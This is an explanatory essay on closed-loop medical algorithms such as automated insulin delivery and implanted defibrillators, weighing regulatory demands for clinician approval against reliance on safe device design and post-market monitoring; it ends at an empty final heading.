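# Safety by Design and Human-in-the-Loop Requirements for Closed-Loop Medical Algorithms

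## Closed-loop medical devices and the ways a person can be involved

A closed-loop medical device measures something in a patient's body, such as the glucose level, and adjusts a treatment in response without waiting for anyone's approval. Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators have worked this way for decades, as Li, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. A more recent example is automated insulin delivery, in which a glucose sensor, an algorithm and a pump together set the insulin dose. Researchers have also tested closed-loop systems that control the depth of anaesthesia.

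Policies on artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, however, often call for clinician review. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025), in its *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care*, wants a licensed physician to review all AI outputs before they affect care. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve such outputs, though Toro-Tobon and colleagues consider this safeguard flawed. In August 2026, the head of the American Medical Association said that physicians "have to be in the loop", and the same week *JAMA* published an opinion piece arguing that keeping them there may lead to worse outcomes (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). The dispute is over whether a person must approve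 what a medical algorithm does, or whether a manufacturer can make that approval unnecessary by building enough safety into the device and demonstrating it before use.

### The feedback loop

Insulin delivery illustrates the parts of the loop. People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it. The dose has to stay within a narrow range, because too little lets glucose rise and too much can lower it enough to cause a seizure. The *sensor* is a probe under the skin that measures glucose in the fluid around the cells. The *controller* is an algorithm, running on the pump or a phone, that compares the reading with a *set point* (the value or range it tries to hold) and calculates a dose from the difference. The *actuator* is the pump, which delivers the insulin under the skin. The sensor then measures how the patient's glucose has changed,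 and the cycle repeats from the new reading. This feedback closes the loop. A pump that followed a fixed timetable regardless of glucose would be open-loop.

A *disturbance* is anything outside the loop that pushes the variable off course. For glucose, the main ones are meals and exercise, which are hard to correct for because the sensor and the insulin both lag. The sensor's reading trails blood glucose, most noticeably when glucose is changing fast, as *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* explains. Insulin delivered under the skin takes time to act and cannot be removed. A controller that responded only to the present reading would keep adding insulin after it had already given enough. Current systems therefore forecast glucose, most commonly 30 to 60 minutes ahead, and steer towards targets that range from 87 to 180 mg/dL (4.8 to 10 mmol/L) depending on the product and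 its settings, according to the review *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*.

The approved products mostly use one of three sorts of controller, which *Closed-loop therapy* lists as proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, model predictive control and fuzzy logic. A PID controller, a staple of industrial engineering, computes

u(t) = K_P·e(t) + K_I·∫e(t)dt + K_D·de(t)/dt

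where u is the rate of insulin and e is measured glucose minus the set point. The first term responds to the size of the gap now, the second to how much gap has built up over time, and the third to how fast the gap is growing or closing. The Ks are weights that engineers choose. With a set point of 6 mmol/L, a reading of 9 and rising gets more insulin than a reading of 9 and falling, because the third term is positive in one case and negative in the other.

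Model predictive control uses equations for how a patient's glucose responds to insulin. The software uses these equations to compare possible dosing plans, delivers the first step of the best one, and recalculates at the next reading. Fuzzy logic uses rules of thumb like those a diabetes nurse might give, such as "if glucose is high and still rising, give a bit more insulin", with graded categories instead of sharp cut-offs.

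The FDA calls closed-loop medical devices "physiologic closed-loop controlled devices". Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines them as devices that automatically adjust or maintain a physiologic variable by delivering or removing energy or a substance, using feedback from a sensor on the patient. The document is non-binding and consists mostly of design recommendations to manufacturers.

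| Type of device | What it measures | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia machine | Anaesthetic gas in exhaled breath, or brain activity on an electroencephalogram (EEG) | Concentration of inhaled anaesthetic, or rate of infused drug |
| Ventilator or oxygen device | Oxygen saturation, or gas in exhaled breath | Settings such as oxygen fraction and airway pressure |
| Blood-pressure system | Blood pressure | Rate of fluid or of drugs that act on the vessels |
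| Automated insulin delivery | Blood glucose | Insulin |
| Warming or cooling system | Body temperature | Heat added or removed |

The FDA says that elements of this document may apply to pacemakers, but that implants raise further considerations, such as long-term use.

Most of the medical software now called AI is clinical decision support rather than closed-loop control. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA)'s *Proposed Policy Positions* defines decision support as a computerised tool that provides timely, person-specific information. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a typical case in which an AI tool flags a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious, while the endocrinologist performing the ultrasound judges it a benign cyst. An error in such a tool has to pass through someone's judgement before it reaches the patient, whereas an error in a closed loop does not. *Artificial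 Intelligence in Neurology* warns against using the terms "decision support" and "closed loop" interchangeably, because in closed-loop devices that stimulate the nervous system, an error in the model can directly alter the therapy. For the same reason, AMIA holds that systems that act directly on patient data should face the highest regulatory scrutiny, while tools that work through a clinician are generally lower risk.

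### In, on and out of the loop

AMIA also complains that "human-in-the-loop" is "widely endorsed but poorly defined". Asking what happens when the person does nothing clears up much of the confusion. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its definitions on this question.

A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve or carry out each action before it takes effect, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The distinction falls between two adjacent levels of an established scale of automation. At the lower level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next, the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer proceeds. The two systems can look almost identical on a screen, but if the supervisor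 has left the room, the first gives no treatment and the second gives treatment unchecked. Baum and Laux count a mandatory signature as a gate even when signing has become routine, and a person who watches attentively and rightly leaves the system alone is still on the loop.

A person on the loop may not watch closely. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) compares the role to that of a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office.

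A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and no person can intervene in time to change that action. Baum and Laux's example is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver cannot correct the braking as it happens, though the driver may have been able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. They treat such advance limits as a third, "anticipatory" form of being on the loop, provided that somebody can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits later. That is a reasonable way to describe control over the system as a whole. For any single act of braking, the driver is out of the loop. (The legal term "human oversight" is broader than all of these, and takes in the ability to understand, monitor, override or stop a system.)

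These descriptions fit actions better than devices, because one device can combine them. For example, a clinician prescribes an insulin system and sets its limits and starting values. At lunch, the system calculates a meal dose only if the patient enters the carbohydrate in the meal, so the patient is in the loop for that dose. Day and night, the controller also raises and lowers the insulin on its own, and no one approves the individual adjustments. During the afternoon, the patient can check a phone and suspend delivery, and is therefore on the loop. At three in the morning, the patient is asleep, and unless an alarm goes off, nobody is in a position to change the next dose.

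Engineers call such systems hybrid, and nearly all commercial ones are of this kind. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* identifies one partial exception, the iLet, whose users roughly describe the meal instead of counting carbohydrates. According to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, people misjudge or forget their carbohydrate entries, which worsens their glucose control after meals. The same review calls detecting unannounced meals one of the hardest problems in achieving full automation, so designers cannot simply remove the person from this step.

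### Which person

The patient in that example does most of the supervising, an arrangement many policies were not written for. The WMA's "physician-in-the-loop" means a licensed physician "rather than any user". The FDA, by contrast, tells manufacturers to consider whether physicians, nurses, other clinical staff, patients or other caregivers will operate the device. In an operating theatre, the patient is unconscious and an anaesthetist supervises from a few feet away. At home, the patient supervises, or a parent does for a small child, and a clinician reviews the data every few months.

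People who assemble their own systems are at the far end of the range. *I spend more time on the ecosystem than on the disease* reports an interview with Jesper, who runs a loop on his iPhone, with about 300 glucose measurements a day, and checks it on his watch. Users like him program the app themselves from open-source code. Jesper both operates and monitors the system, and no physician reviews anything before the insulin goes in.

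A strict reading of the WMA's rule would exclude this, and would also exclude approved insulin systems if their algorithms count as AI. However, the WMA accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently under human accountability, though it does not list those tasks. AMIA wants people involved in a device's design, in the decision to deploy it and in monitoring it afterwards, as well as at the bedside.

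### The arithmetic of time

A controller that acts every five minutes acts 288 times a day. If a clinician had to approve each action, and needed only thirty seconds to check the reading and agree, one patient would take up 2.4 hours of the clinician's day and ten patients would take up all 24. If the patient had to approve each action instead, they would have to be woken 96 times during eight hours of sleep.

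Not every product makes 288 adjustments a day. *Closed-loop therapy* gives an interval of 5 to 10 minutes for the approved systems. According to *Fully closed-loop control with ultra-rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, CamAPS FX, a phone-based system with a nominal glucose target of 5.8 mmol/L, adjusts every 8 to 12 minutes, or 120 to 180 times a day, which is still far too often for anyone to approve each adjustment.

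An implanted defibrillator acts far less often than the pump, but it must act within seconds. It delivers a shock when the heart falls into a rhythm that no longer pumps blood, and the patient may be unconscious before anyone could read a request for approval. Requiring approval is therefore impractical, as it is for the pump, which makes too many decisions for a person to approve each one.

Insulin controllers and defibrillators also differ in how much a person on the loop can do. A single five-minute insulin adjustment is small, and the controller or the patient can correct it after the next reading. A defibrillator's shock is large and nobody can undo it, so nearly all of the useful human control comes beforehand, when a cardiologist programs the thresholds at which the device will fire.

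### The size of the field, and whether it is AI

Rokach (2026), in the preprint *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, gives some idea of how much research goes into devices of this kind. Rokach searched ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of clinical studies, up to the end of April 2026 and used language models to identify 8,532 trials that involve AI. Of these, 184 (about 2%) were at the highest of four levels of autonomy, which covers closed-loop or adaptive systems that change a treatment without mandatory human review of each decision.

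About 130 of the 184 trials concern insulin. Rokach's results section gives the number as 125, while the discussion and appendix give "approximately 130". The appendix also lists roughly ten trials in anaesthesia and sedation, ten in breathing and oxygen, eight in nervous system stimulation and brain-computer interfaces, six in blood pressure, and one in antibiotic delivery. These groups total about 165, leaving some twenty trials unaccounted for.

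The count is also uncertain because language models did most of the sorting, and a stricter label in the same data yields only 6 semi-autonomous trials. Rokach attributes the gap to inconsistent labelling and prefers the larger figure. The concentration on insulin is probably real, since Rokach's explanation makes good engineering sense: closed loops have become established where a stable, continuous signal, such as glucose, can guide them.

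One of the 184 compares a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and feedback, with experienced anaesthesiologists in controlling the anaesthetic ciprofol during surgical abortion. No anaesthesiologist takes part in the algorithm's dosing decisions. Rokach describes the algorithm's policy as continually changing in response to the patient.

Few would deny that this is AI. A PID formula is much harder to classify. It is conventional control software, in which an engineer writes an explicit rule and another engineer can tell from the rule what the software will do. Whether that counts as AI depends on the definition, which has changed over time. Rokach recalls that MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that ran on hand-written rules, was at the cutting edge of AI in its day, whereas many later systems that would once have been called AI came to be seen as ordinary software. Li and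 colleagues say that the software in pacemakers and defibrillators "may or may not be seen to be AI".

Li and colleagues adopt the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives and make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, this includes an insulin controller, since people chose its set point and its decisions influence a real body. The German engineering association VDE likewise calls automated insulin delivery an AI-based medical device in *Porträts von virtuellen Krankenpflegekräften* (2025). *Closed-Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* takes a narrower view, contrasting "fixed-logic devices" with AI-enabled ones that can update their decision thresholds over time. The FDA's document on closed-loop devices makes no specific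 recommendations on machine learning and asks manufacturers who use it to discuss their plans with the agency, which suggests that the FDA regards learning as optional in a closed-loop device.

A *locked* algorithm keeps the same rules after release, while an *adaptive* one changes its rules as it receives data. Some products do not fit clearly into either category. CamAPS FX, for example, uses model predictive control, an established engineering method, but recalculates the user's insulin sensitivity as it runs.

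Whether a glucose controller counts as AI matters to both sides of the dispute. If it does, the record of automated insulin delivery, good or bad, is a record of AI treating patients without anyone approving the dose, and a strict physician-in-the-loop rule would forbid a treatment already in clinical use. If it does not, the rule does not apply to the pump, but the pump's record is much weaker evidence about systems that learned their behaviour from data.

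## The case for requiring a human overseer

Much of the recent argument for mandatory oversight comes from a dispute over European law. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's requirements and regulating their AI through medical device law instead. Doctors, medical students, consumer groups and academics objected.

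Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulatory science at the Dresden University of Technology, told Medical Device Network that the AI Act's Article 14 requirements are "completely needed" for medical devices. He does not mind moving the AI rules into device law, which he thinks could work better in practice, but he worries that nobody knows when, or whether, all of them would reappear there. He also thinks that responsible manufacturers were already doing most of what the Act requires.

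The European Medical Students' Association (EMSA) goes further and opposes the change outright as "a clear patient safety risk". It appeals to the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a protection when serious harm is possible. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) joined hospital, pharmacist, consumer and digital rights groups in an open letter, *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026). The letter calls the Commission's plan "an unacceptable rollback" and lists human oversight among the safeguards that patients would lose. Doctors' associations have an obvious interest in rules that require doctors, so the signature of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, adds some weight to the letter.

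### Approval, or the power to stop

Some of these groups want a person to approve each action (a human in the loop), while others want only that a person be able to monitor the system and stop it (a human on the loop).

The WMA makes the strong demand most clearly, since it requires a physician to review every output before it affects care. The German Medical Association (2026) makes the weaker demand, although it sounds just as strict. It holds that physicians cannot delegate oversight, "especially not to AI", and that someone must always ensure it, but the powers it asks for are those in Article 14: to decide against using the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it safely. Gilbert, the students and the signatories of the open letter are also defending Article 14.

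The World Health Organization (WHO) made the protection of human autonomy its first principle for medical AI, according to UN News's *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021). Under the text that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2022) reissued, humans should stay "in full control" of medical decisions, but the amount of oversight can depend on the risk, as long as it is meaningful. Its examples are choosing whether to use AI for a particular decision, varying how much discretion people keep, and letting a clinician override the system. This does not require a human to approve every decision, so it is looser than the review-and-approve recommendation that Toro-Tobon and colleagues attribute to the WHO. Another WHO paper does call for "human-in-the-loop decision gateways", according to Health Tech World's *WHO paper sets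 out emerging challenges and opportunities in health AI*, but for assessing research evidence, not for controlling a device.

Other statements fit either demand. In the World Health Professions Alliance's *WHA79 Individual Statement* (2026), bodies representing 47 million dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists say that licensed professionals must "retain final clinical authority". An intensive care doctor can have final authority over a ventilator without approving each breath. In June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted policies to keep AI under "physician oversight", as Physicians Practice reported in *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). The association's head, however, later spoke of physicians being "in the loop".

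Supporters of both demands draw on four main arguments.

### What the sensor does not measure

A controller acts only on the measurements it receives, usually one or a few. The same reading can have several causes that need different treatments. A clinician can examine the patient, read the notes and order tests to find the cause. This wider view is a reason to require that a clinician be able to step in.

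Consider a patient in intensive care after abdominal surgery. A closed-loop system measures blood pressure and adjusts a vasopressor, a drug that raises pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The patient then starts to bleed inside the abdomen, where nobody can see it. To a first approximation,

blood pressure = blood flow × resistance of the vessels

Suppose, for illustration, flow is 5 litres a minute and resistance is 16 units, giving the target pressure of 80 mmHg. As the patient loses blood, the heart has less to pump, and flow drops to 4 litres. Pressure would fall to 64, but the controller raises the dose until resistance reaches 20 and pressure returns to 80. As the bleeding continues, flow drops to 3.2 litres. The controller raises the dose again, resistance reaches 25, and pressure is still 80.

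The controller's reading is normal, but the patient's organs are getting 36% less blood than before, and the drug does not treat the bleeding. A controller that gave fluid instead would replace the lost volume but would not close the wound either. A clinician at the bedside might notice a racing heart, cold hands or a swelling abdomen, and call a surgeon.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers identify this kind of gap, where accepted practice relies on a comprehensive assessment of the patient but the device will use a single variable. A designer could narrow the gap by adding a heart-rate input, a ceiling on the dose or an alarm that sounds when the dose keeps climbing. Any of these might catch this particular bleed. Supporters of oversight can answer that somebody had to think of the bleed first, and that a clinician can look for causes that no designer included.

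The case also shows how automation can make the overseer's job harder. A nurse who has to raise the dose by hand four times in an hour has four occasions to ask why. When the controller raises it instead, the nurse loses those occasions and sees a reassuring number on the monitor. The FDA warns that users who interact less with the patient may lose track of the patient's condition, and *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* mentions the concern that closed-loop devices give caregivers a "false sense of security". Besides a stop button, the overseer would therefore need to see the rising dose as well as the steady pressure, and have time to think about both. On the related matter of resources, CPME's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says that human oversight must be of "high quality".

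At home, the argument depends instead on what the patient knows. A person with diabetes cannot give themselves a full clinical examination, but they know when they are about to go for a run, which the glucose sensor cannot detect until their glucose starts to fall.

### Situations that nobody tested

Before release, a manufacturer can test a device only in conditions that its engineers think of and can reproduce, but other conditions will arise in hospitals and homes. In an unforeseen situation, a controller keeps applying its rule, whereas a person may recognise that the rule no longer fits.

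The first two premises are hard to dispute. The FDA lists other drugs, changes in the patient's position, disease progression and daily rhythms in the body among the things that can disturb a closed loop. Even twenty such conditions, each either present or absent, would combine in over a million ways. Most combinations would be harmless, but no trial could enrol patients in all of them to find the harmful ones. *A Lumped-Parameter Model* states that limited animal and clinical studies may not test a closed-loop device comprehensively enough.

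Loops can also disturb one another. The FDA's example is a system that controls blood pressure with one drug and depth of anaesthesia with another. Anaesthetics can lower blood pressure, so each change in the anaesthetic dose may trigger a change in the blood pressure drug. *Fully automated life support*, a pilot study in healthy pigs, ran several treatment loops at the same time, which its researchers believe was a first. They concluded that designers need to account for interactions between loops. Because the pigs were healthy, the results may not hold for a patient with heart failure and an infection.

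Christian Lovis, who leads CPME's work on AI, argues in CPME's *‘Move fast and break things’ must not endanger patient safety* (2026) that generative AI needs tailored rules, such as human oversight, because it may give different results for the same prompt. If he is right, passing a test once is weaker evidence of how the software will handle the next case than it would be for a fixed formula. This concern does not apply to a PID controller, which gives the same output for the same inputs and stored history.

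None of this shows that a human overseer is the remedy. *A Lumped-Parameter Model* addresses the shortage of test data with a mathematical model of the circulation on which engineers can test automated fluid systems. Better simulation would reduce the number of untested situations without involving anyone at the bedside. Some would remain, so the argument depends on the third premise, that people handle those situations better than the device does. That is an empirical question, which EMSA's precautionary principle does not settle. Precaution favours keeping an overseer who prevents harm, but it could equally count against a rule that delays treatment while someone reads a screen.

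### Someone who can answer for the treatment

A patient can ask why a doctor chose a treatment, disagree with the choice and refuse the treatment. Supporters of oversight argue that patients are entitled to this, and that they lose it if no one understands the treatment well enough to explain it or has the power to change it. The argument is moral as well as practical, so it would still apply if the device never made a mistake.

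The WMA says patients should have the right to an understandable explanation of how AI contributes to their care and the right to dispute recommendations they think are wrong. Where feasible, they should also be able to refuse AI-mediated treatment and ask for an assessment by humans alone. The German Medical Association argues that because physicians are responsible for the whole course of diagnosis and treatment, they must be able to oversee all of it, including what a machine learning system recommends. It would be unfair to hold a doctor responsible for something she could not control.

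The WHO guidance adds that a machine's autonomy should be "intrinsically reversible", meaning that people can restrict it and take it back. It also says that patients harmed by an algorithm should have access to redress, including compensation. Under the guidance, the redress process should identify what the manufacturer and the clinical user each contributed to the harm, so that the clinician does not answer for everything. Institutions also have a duty to take responsibility for the algorithms they use, even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached a result.

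That last provision weakens the link between answering for a treatment and approving it. A hospital can compensate a patient even if none of its staff approved the dose. An anaesthetist can explain why she chose automated control, what target she set and when she would have switched it off, even if she approved none of the individual adjustments. The WMA accepts that full technical understanding is sometimes impractical, and in those cases allows "consent for governance", in which patients place justified trust in their physicians, institutions and regulators. The argument therefore gives good support to having an identifiable person with real power to intervene, but little support to having that person approve every action. It also needs some adjustment for patients under anaesthesia, who depend on someone else to ask questions or refuse treatment for them at the time.

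### Faults that appear only in use

Even a device that passes every test may perform worse later. The WMA says AI systems can drift from their original performance when they are used on patients unlike those in the training data, when clinical practice changes, or over time in the same population. EMSA lists drift among the risks that regulation would no longer cover. People's behaviour changes as well. The FDA says use errors related to automation are not always predictable until people use the device in realistic conditions, so it recommends that manufacturers who run clinical studies record how users respond, including when a fault puts the device into its fallback mode.

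Supporters of this requirement argue that someone must monitor the system after release because some of the evidence arrives only then. The AI Act assigns part of this work to the "deployer", such as a hospital that uses the system. The German Medical Association points out that deployers must assign people to oversee the system, control its input data, and monitor and report incidents. EU device law has no deployer role, so the association fears that nobody would have these duties. In a review of the EU reforms, Kolfschooten and colleagues also warn that the changes may weaken oversight in clinical use and make it less clear who is accountable.

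This supports having a person at the bedside more for some faults than for others. If a sensor comes loose and starts sending nonsense, someone in the room may spot it within minutes. But if a software update doubles the rate of a complication from 1% to 2% of patients, a clinician with 50 patients on the device would expect half a case before the update and one case after it, and could not tell the difference from chance. Finding that fault requires someone to analyse pooled records from thousands of patients.

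Implanted defibrillators illustrate the second kind of fault. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* describes randomised trials in which conventional settings triggered treatment too quickly and more conservative ones reduced inappropriate therapy. Physicians were overseeing these devices, but establishing which settings were better required comparisons between large groups of patients. The WHO's idea of "human warranty" allows for this, since it places human supervision both before and after the algorithm acts, at the points where patients, professionals and designers together decide it is most needed.

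### Devices that already act without approval

Taken literally, the strong demand would forbid pacemakers, implanted defibrillators and insulin systems, and so harm the patients it was meant to protect.

Supporters can reply that medicine allowed these exceptions for reasons that do not extend to AI in general. One reason is that the tasks are narrow, and the WMA's own exception is likewise for "specific, well-defined tasks". *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* describes such work as "high-attention, low-complexity" and expects clinicians to use the time they save on the overall strategy of care. *Fully automated life support* takes a similar view, even though its experiment allowed no human intervention in the pigs' treatment. It favours giving caregivers more time for the targets and the overall picture, and cites earlier work that says closed loops are not meant to replace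 the anaesthesia provider.

Another reason is that engineers understand the physiology well enough to set limits in advance. They know roughly how insulin lowers glucose and how a shock can restore a heartbeat. *Closed‐Loop AI Systems for Arrhythmia Management* notes that pacemakers and defibrillators act by preset rules. For controllers that learn, the paper also calls for a clinician override, a log of why the device acted, and a separate layer of software that blocks any action outside approved bounds. It treats human oversight as mandatory wherever an algorithm's output affects treatment, but does not call for human approval before each shock.

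The third part of the reply is that these devices work in supervised settings. This is true of an operating theatre, where an anaesthetist is present throughout, but much less true of automated insulin delivery at home. A supporter of the requirement could reasonably count the prescription, the programmed limits and the periodic reviews as supervision, but would then be accepting the weaker demand, under which a human no longer has to approve each action.

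The reply therefore supports the strong demand only as a default with exceptions. It makes most sense for infrequent, serious decisions that leave time for review, such as whether to operate on a thyroid nodule. For continuous control, only the weaker demand, that a human have the power to stop the device, is defensible, and even that needs interpretation. With a defibrillator, it can only mean that a cardiologist can reprogram the device or switch it off.

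## The case for relying on safe design instead

Critics of mandatory review say it puts the safeguard in the wrong place. They want manufacturers to build safety into the device and prove it before release, so that patients do not depend on somebody paying attention at the bedside. Lawyers, regulatory specialists and clinicians have each supplied parts of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. What matters is the patient's residual risk, the risk that remains after all control measures.
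2. For some tasks, a person cannot act fast enough, often enough or attentively enough to lower that risk.
3. Design measures can lower it, and manufacturers can test them before release.
4. For those tasks, a mandatory overseer therefore adds work, and sometimes danger, without adding safety.

The conclusion applies only to tasks that people supervise badly. Someone could accept it for an insulin pump and still want a surgeon to decide who needs an operation.

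### Is risk all that matters?

ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Under this definition, human oversight is one more risk control, and it is worth having only if it reduces the overall risk.

Lawmakers want human overseers for other reasons too. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles a person might play in an algorithmic decision, including correcting errors, justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, taking responsibility for it and slowing the process down. An argument about residual risk covers only some of these roles, so it does not address the objection of a patient who wants a human to decide even if the machine is safer. That objection is weaker for individual insulin adjustments, since someone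 can take responsibility for a treatment without approving each dose.

Crootof and colleagues also describe what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for something an algorithm does badly, without asking how the two will work together. The combination then has problems of its own, such as a reviewer who stops checking. Crootof and colleagues would regulate the person and machine as a single system. They take no position on whether to delegate decisions to algorithms, partly because, they say, they generally disagree with each other. The paper therefore supports the complaint about careless oversight rules, but not the claim that design can replace oversight.

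### Tasks that people supervise badly

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter published by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), Koen Cobbaert classifies controllability as direct control, supervisory control or no control, which correspond to a human in, on and out of the loop. Nearly the same text appears in *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation* (2021) from COCIR, a trade association for makers of imaging, electromedical and health IT products. According to COCIR, a person can take control only if they know what is going on and have enough time and some means to intervene. Where those conditions are not met, it may be safer to take the person out of the loop.

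Both texts give the example of an AI-based robot for eye surgery. The surgeon may not be able to sense or decide quickly and accurately enough to correct the robot's movement, and may not know what state the robot is in when taking over. Both texts recommend continuous oversight of the robot's performance and periodic reviews of its results, for single patients or groups.

Cobbaert's other example is a partly automated car, which might go 100,000 kilometres before it has an accident. By then the driver may trust it too much to pay attention and take over in time. The same problem would affect someone approving insulin doses. If a controller made one dangerous adjustment in every 10,000, and acted 288 times a day, the reviewer would see one about every 35 days, and would come to think checking was pointless after approving so many safe ones in between.

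Clinicians can also be too slow when treatment is adjusted over weeks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in people with type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose physicians adjusted it. Because the trial compared the AI with ordinary care, it does not isolate the effect of requiring a clinician's approval.

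COCIR stands to benefit from this argument, and said in the same document that Europe needed no new rules for medical AI. It concedes, however, that automation can erode users' skills or require more training. The three conditions for taking control are sensible regardless of who proposes them, and a manufacturer that wants supervision to work can also use them to decide what to provide.

### Design first, instructions last

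Device regulation already puts safe design ahead of relying on users to be careful. ISO 14971 gives manufacturers an order of priority for controlling risk, and Annex I of the EU Medical Device Regulation legally requires much the same order. The examples below show how that order might apply to an insulin overdose.

| Priority | Type of control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe design and manufacture | The controller cannot order more than a fixed amount of insulin per hour |
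| 2 | Protective measures, including alarms | A separate program suspends delivery when glucose is heading too low, and an alarm sounds |
| 3 | Information for safety and, where appropriate, training | The manual tells the user to check a doubtful reading with a finger-prick test |

The limit on insulin works even if the user is asleep or has not read the manual. The alarm helps at night only if it wakes someone, and the finger-prick test helps only if the user remembers the instruction, suspects the reading and has a test strip.

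Neither text lists a supervising clinician as a separate type of control. The display, alarm and stop button used for supervision are protective measures that the manufacturer can build and test. A clear display can also make the clinician more likely to notice a problem, understand it and press the button, but beyond that the manufacturer has to rely on information and training, which both texts list last.

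With mandatory approval, the device withholds treatment until somebody signs. Even if this mechanism is perfectly reliable, it prevents a wrong dose only if the person signing can tell that the dose is wrong, so most of its value still depends on the weakest type of control.

ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to verify that their controls work and to check whether those controls create new hazards. A manufacturer that counts on a clinician to catch errors should therefore have evidence that clinicians do catch them. It should also work out what happens when the clinician responds late or rejects a correct dose.

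Under this order, manufacturers cannot rely on a clinician to handle a hazard that they could reasonably have designed out. But the order does not show that an overseer is unnecessary, because manufacturers are supposed to continue to the next measure on the list while risk remains. A supporter of oversight can say that the clinician is there for whatever the engineers could not remove.

### Price's proposal

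In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025), W. Nicholson Price, who earlier co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, divides the work of keeping medical AI safe among the clinicians who use it, the hospitals that install it, and central bodies such as the FDA. He thinks that too much of this work falls to clinicians and that they are poorly prepared for it.

In an interview with Michigan Law, Price gave three reasons clinicians may not catch an AI's errors. They often lack the time to double-check, they tend to defer to a machine that is usually right (automation bias), and many trained before medical schools taught anything about AI errors. Toro-Tobon and colleagues add that going along with the AI is easier than overriding it, even when it leads to a needless biopsy. In their thyroid example, an endocrinologist who overrides the AI must document the decision, reassure the patient and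 justify not doing a biopsy, and may be liable if the AI turns out to be right.

Price's other concern is that often no suitable clinician is available. If an ophthalmologist has to check every answer from a tool that does some of an ophthalmologist's work, the tool is no help to a town without one. Price (2024), in *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4*, cites IDx-DR, which is meant to provide a specialist's skill in diagnosing diabetic eye disease where there is no specialist. He also warns that a system designed for an expert with plenty of time may fail when that expert is absent, perhaps without anyone noticing.

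The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his two-stage remedy. For now, hospitals and regulators should give clinicians limited, clearly defined tasks, training and support. In the longer run, the FDA and medical organisations should test how AI performs with minimal oversight from clinicians, and experts should audit random samples of its work after release. People would still check the system, but they would sample its results instead of approving each one.

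Price's examples mostly concern diagnosis, but his standard suits closed-loop devices well. If a patient will use a pump at home without a clinician, a test in which a clinician approves every dose would not show whether the pump is safe.

### When a second check makes things worse

A reviewer can stop a wrong decision but can also block a right one. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how often the device is wrong. Suppose the device is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, and the reviewer catches half of the wrong decisions but rejects 1% of the right ones. In 100,000 decisions, the reviewer would stop 50 errors and block 999 correct treatments. Review would reduce harm only if the average device error did more than about twenty times as much damage as the average mistaken rejection.

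If the device were wrong once in 20 decisions, the same reviewer would stop 2,500 errors and block 950 correct treatments. Review would then be worthwhile even if blocking a correct treatment did as much harm as allowing an error. The harm from a mistaken rejection also depends on the treatment. Rejecting a needed defibrillator shock could be fatal, whereas missing one five-minute insulin adjustment hardly matters, so the main drawback of reviewing insulin adjustments is the work involved.

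*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA* by Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, makes a similar claim about diagnosis and other mental work. They argue that once AI alone consistently does better than physicians alone, a human correcting the AI is likely to make it worse. According to Medical Economics, they cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a human helped where humans were better and hurt where AI was better. They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. One author runs an AI health company, and another has investments in that company and in OpenAI.

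In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026), the physician Sumant Ranji objects that improving a measurable step does not prove that patients do better. He points to a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI tool improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. The tool supported clinicians, so the trial cannot show how AI would perform alone. But Ranji's point still applies to arguments from residual risk, because that risk is harm to the patient, and a controller that tracks its set point perfectly may still leave the patient worse off.

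### Who benefits from the clinician's signature?

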